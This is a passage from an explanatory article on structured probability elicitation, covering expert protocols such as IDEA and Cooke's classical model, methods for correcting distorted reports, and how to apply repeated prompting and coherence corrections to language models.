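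The IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is cheaper, since 10 to 20 experts can take part by email. They answer privately, discuss the anonymised results, then answer privately again. They don't have to agree, because the analyst averages the final answers. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, gives an example in which experts estimated the density of starfish on a coral reef. In the first round, all but one gave 0.5 or less, but the outlier raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. The discussion clearly helped, though taking the median of the first-round answers would also have removed most of the error.

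The two protocols differ on when experts should see the evidence. In SHELF, experts review it before they answer, to prevent selective recall. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background information until after the first round, because experts may anchor on the numbers in it. Both dangers are real, and which is worse probably depends on the question. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which of the leading protocols is most accurate, because a fair test would need many experts, randomly assigned to protocols, and many questions whose answers later became known.

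### The four-step question

For quantities, IDEA uses a format from *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010). The elicitor asks the expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, then asks how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth. The expert chooses the confidence level after giving the range, instead of finding a range to match a given level.

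To compare experts, the analyst converts all the ranges to the same confidence level, usually 80% or 90%. Suppose an expert gives a best estimate of 40 and a range of 20 to 70, and is 60% confident that the range contains the true value. To get an 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of about 13 to 80.

This stretching is only approximate. If the expert's beliefs follow a normal distribution, a 60% range extends 0.84 standard deviations on either side of the centre. Stretching it increases that distance to 1.12, but a true 80% range extends 1.28, so the new range covers only 74%. Shrinking a 95% range in the same way produces an "80%" range that covers 90%. Hemming and colleagues use the conversion mainly to help the discussion, and invite experts to change any range that no longer reflects what they think.

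In three studies with a total of 79 experts in public health and ecology, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% intervals elicited with the four-step question contained the truth 68.1% of the time. This overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3) was much smaller than in earlier research, though the earlier studies used different people and questions. Two of the studies also compared the four-step question with a three-point question, which leaves out the final confidence rating. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the advantage could be tiny or very large.

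The order of the steps seems to matter less. Supporters of starting with the extremes say it makes people consider more possibilities and stops them anchoring on their best estimate. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 550 people. The order did not affect how well calibrated the intervals were, and it significantly affected the accuracy of best estimates in only one of nine tests. However, all nine differences favoured starting with the range, by 0.6 to 3.8 points on errors of around 20. The nine results aren't all independent, because the tests within each experiment used the same people, but a small benefit is quite possible.

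### Weighting experts by test questions

Some experts are much better than others at expressing uncertainty, and credentials are a poor guide to which ones. Roger Cooke's "classical model" measures this skill. Experts answer about 10 to 15 test questions from their field, whose answers the elicitor knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median estimate, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

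If an expert's limits and median are right, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the lower limit, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the upper limit, and 5% above. The accuracy score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch with these percentages at least as large as the one observed. A second score rewards narrower distributions. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts with very low accuracy scores get no weight. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate.

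The quadratic rule can give a badly calibrated forecaster a better score than a perfectly calibrated one. In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) imagines two forecasters who spread 1,000 rain forecasts evenly over ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. When the first gives a probability of rain, it rains on exactly that share of days. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second scores higher (0.835 against 0.665) because their forecasts separate the wet days from the dry ones. Cooke takes this as a reason to score calibration separately. But the second forecaster's record is also more useful, since an elicitor who knew the pattern could tell from each forecast whether it would rain.

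Performance weights beat equal weights on the questions used to set them in 76 of 78 studies, as expected. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the advantage persists on other questions, and whether the scoring gives experts a reason to answer each question honestly. According to Cooke, Clemen left out one test question at a time, predicted it with weights from the rest, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, because leaving out a question that one expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction of that question. When he split the questions in half instead, performance weights beat equal weights in 20 of 26 comparisons.

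Later data are more favourable to performance weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights on the method's own combined score in 42 of 49 studies, but the whole gain came from narrower distributions. Average statistical accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, so someone mainly worried about overconfidence might prefer equal weights. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, added Cooke's weights to an IDEA exercise on the Great Barrier Reef and concluded that the weights can help, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance.

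How an analyst combines the answers can also distort them. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions gives weight to both experts' ranges. Cooke and colleagues describe a question about contaminated beef samples on which 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to the true value of 200. Analysts using IDEA usually average the limits. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against this method but keep it because it is simple.

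No set of weights can remove a distortion that affects every expert equally. For that, the elicitor has to correct the reports themselves.

### Calculating backwards

In 2009, Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed measuring each person's distortion with events whose probabilities are known, such as dice rolls. The elicitor plots the person's reports against the true probabilities and uses the resulting curve to convert later reports into beliefs. For example, the cautious respondent from the section on payment reports 0.50, 0.74 and 0.83 under the quadratic rule when their beliefs are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. If the same person reports 0.74 for an election outcome, the curve gives a belief of 0.80.

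The curve has to rise everywhere. If someone reports 50% for every belief between 40% and 60%, the report can't be traced back to a single belief. The distortion must also be the same for dice and elections, which is plausible for risk aversion but much less so for a pull towards an equal split. If people feel that pull mainly when they are unsure, a curve drawn from known probabilities could leave their reports uncorrected.

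Zihlmann's method needs no known probabilities. The elicitor randomly gives respondents one of two lists of categories, so that the default *d*, the probability the event would get from an equal split, differs between the groups. The two-list calculation from the section on partitions then applies to the groups' average reports, *r*₁ and *r*₂. With λ again the weight on the default,

$$\lambda = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{d_1 - d_2}, \qquad b = \frac{r_1 - \lambda d_1}{1-\lambda}$$

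Suppose the average report is 0.38 when the event is one of two categories (*d* = 0.5) and 0.26 when it is one of ten (*d* = 0.1). The pull is the difference in reports divided by the difference in *d*, so λ = 0.12/0.4 = 0.3. The belief is (0.38 − 0.15)/0.7, or about 0.33. The ten-category report gives the same result, (0.26 − 0.03)/0.7.

This works only if the two groups have the same average belief, which random assignment achieves if the groups are large. The pull must be linear and equally strong with both lists, and the equal split must be the default. The longer list must not change the belief itself, for example by reminding people of possibilities they had overlooked. Zihlmann suggests checks, such as testing whether changing the default shifts the average report without changing the spread.

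Zihlmann also cites the stability of the corrected belief across designs as evidence for the method. But with only two designs, the averages are bound to agree, because λ is chosen to make them agree. A third list that wasn't used to estimate λ would be a real test.

The estimated pull was 0.13 in the inflation survey, 0.26 for urns, 0.45 among sports bettors and 0.64 for first place in a group of four, so an elicitor would have to measure it again for each task. For first place, the correction turned average reports of 38% and 22% into a belief of 15.5%. The true average is 25%, so people who had looked overconfident or about right now looked underconfident. Zihlmann points out that a similar share, 15.8%, named first as their most likely rank, but the two numbers needn't match, because if everyone gave first place 24% and second place 26%, nobody would name first.

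The correction is less reliable for individuals. In the urn experiment, the corrected belief was at least as close to the right answer as the original report in about 80% of cases, but the correction did not significantly reduce the average error. Applying the average λ overcorrects the answers of people who feel no pull toward the default. For example, with a λ of 0.64 and a default of 50%, a report of 20% becomes a belief of −33%.

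Among the bettors, the correction cut the average absolute error in predicting match results by 0.052, from 0.389, but left the squared error at about 0.201. The squared error is the better guide because exaggerating probabilities can lower the absolute error, and the correction moves reports away from the default. The corrected beliefs predicted people's own bets better on both measures. But a bettor who gives France a 60% chance will bet on France, so moving 60% towards 100% reduces both errors even if the bettor really believed 60%.

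For very rare events, the method is nearly useless. If a yes-or-no question elicits 5% and λ is between 0.09 and 0.11, the corrected belief lies between about 0.5% and −0.6%, a range that includes both 1 in 300 and 1 in 15 million. Preventing the distortion looks more promising than correcting it afterwards. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds and get answer options fine enough to express them.

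Another proposal is to reward teams of forecasters for predicting another team's median forecast, which gives them feedback within days on questions that may take decades to resolve. But if the elicitation format distorts both teams' answers in the same way, a team scores best by including the distortion in its prediction.

### Asking one model many times

People remember their earlier answers, but a model in a new conversation doesn't, so an elicitor can ask it the same thing hundreds of times with different wordings, option orders and lists. The answer to wording *i* on occasion *j* is then roughly

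$$r_{ij} = b + c + \delta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *c* is the distortion that all the wordings share, δ*ᵢ* is the extra distortion from wording *i*, and ε is noise. If the δs average zero and the errors are independent, the mean over *m* wordings with *n* askings each scatters around *b* + *c* with variance

$$\frac{\sigma_\delta^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{mn}$$

Suppose answers vary with a standard deviation of 8 points between wordings and 10 points between repeats of the same wording. Asking 100 times with one wording leaves a standard error of 8.1 points, because repetition doesn't average out the wording's effect. Asking once with each of 100 wordings lowers the standard error to 1.3 points. Neither plan reduces *c*. If every prompt is a yes-or-no question and that format pulls answers towards 50%, the average of a thousand paraphrases still includes the full pull. The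 latent-belief models described earlier have the same problem, since they also assume that some reference answer is undistorted.

The model should also reason afresh each time it is asked. Sampling a hundred numbers after one passage of reasoning gives a precise estimate only of the answer that passage leads to, and another passage might lead to a different one. Asking for several estimates in one reply is not a substitute for repeated asking, and it had mixed results in Jhang's experiments.

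Averaging can hide a failure. In Jhang's anchoring test, the high and low anchors lay at equal ratios from the truth, so a model that repeated every anchor would look very accurate once the logarithms of its answers were averaged. Randomizing the order of options is safer because the order carries no information about the answer. If a model gives an option 6 points too much when it comes first and 6 too little when it comes last, averaging the two orders cancels the effect.

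A single model can serve as both of Zihlmann's groups. An elicitor can ask it about one event in separate conversations, with lists of two, four and ten categories, and check whether a single λ fits all three answers. A single λ won't always fit. For example, no constant pull could account for all the answers from Jev, a commercial model.

### Making the answers add up

In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that language models' probability judgments systematically violate the axioms of probability in ways that resemble people's errors. One remedy is to replace the answers with the nearest set that obeys the axioms. For instance, Qwen gave "entailment" an average probability of 0.11 and "not entailment" 0.42. Treated as one pair of answers, these sum to 0.53, which is 0.47 short of 1. Adding half the shortfall to each gives 0.345 and 0.655, while dividing each by 0.53 gives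 about 0.21 and 0.79.

The first method, adding equal amounts to both probabilities, is guaranteed to reduce the squared error, a result that goes back to de Finetti. It moves the pair to the nearest point on the line where the two probabilities sum to 1. Both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), lie on that line, so the pair moves closer to whichever one is true. Here the total squared error falls by 2 × 0.235² = 0.11 in either case. Dividing by the sum can increase the error, in this example from 0.97 to 1.26 if the label is "entailment".

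A lower error doesn't mean that 0.345 is what the model believes. The axioms can't show which of the two answers was distorted, and they can't detect distortions that leave the sum at 1. In 2025, Zhu, Griffiths and Haijiang Yan tried to avoid reported numbers by fitting a network to models' internal representations of events. They required the probabilities it recovered for an event and its opposite to add up to 1. These probabilities were more coherent than the ones the models stated.

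### Expert protocols for models

Many of SHELF's steps could be used with models, though evidence from human experts is a poor guide to how well they would work. An exact definition of the quantity should help any respondent. An elicitor can also question a model with the dossier in one conversation and without it in another, and so needn't choose between SHELF's order and IDEA's. For probes, the closest equivalent to these precautions is to fit each probe on examples from several contexts.

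Group discussion is riskier, because models often changed their positions after the debates Geng and colleagues staged. Copies of one model are also a poor substitute for IDEA's diverse experts, because they have learned the same mistakes. Using different models helps only where their training has led them to make different mistakes.

Cooke's weights would suit a panel of different models, since an elicitor can easily ask each one thousands of test questions. But a model that has read the answers during training will get a high weight for its memory rather than its judgement. The elicitor would have to use questions whose answers became known only after the models were trained, and withhold search tools while the models answer.
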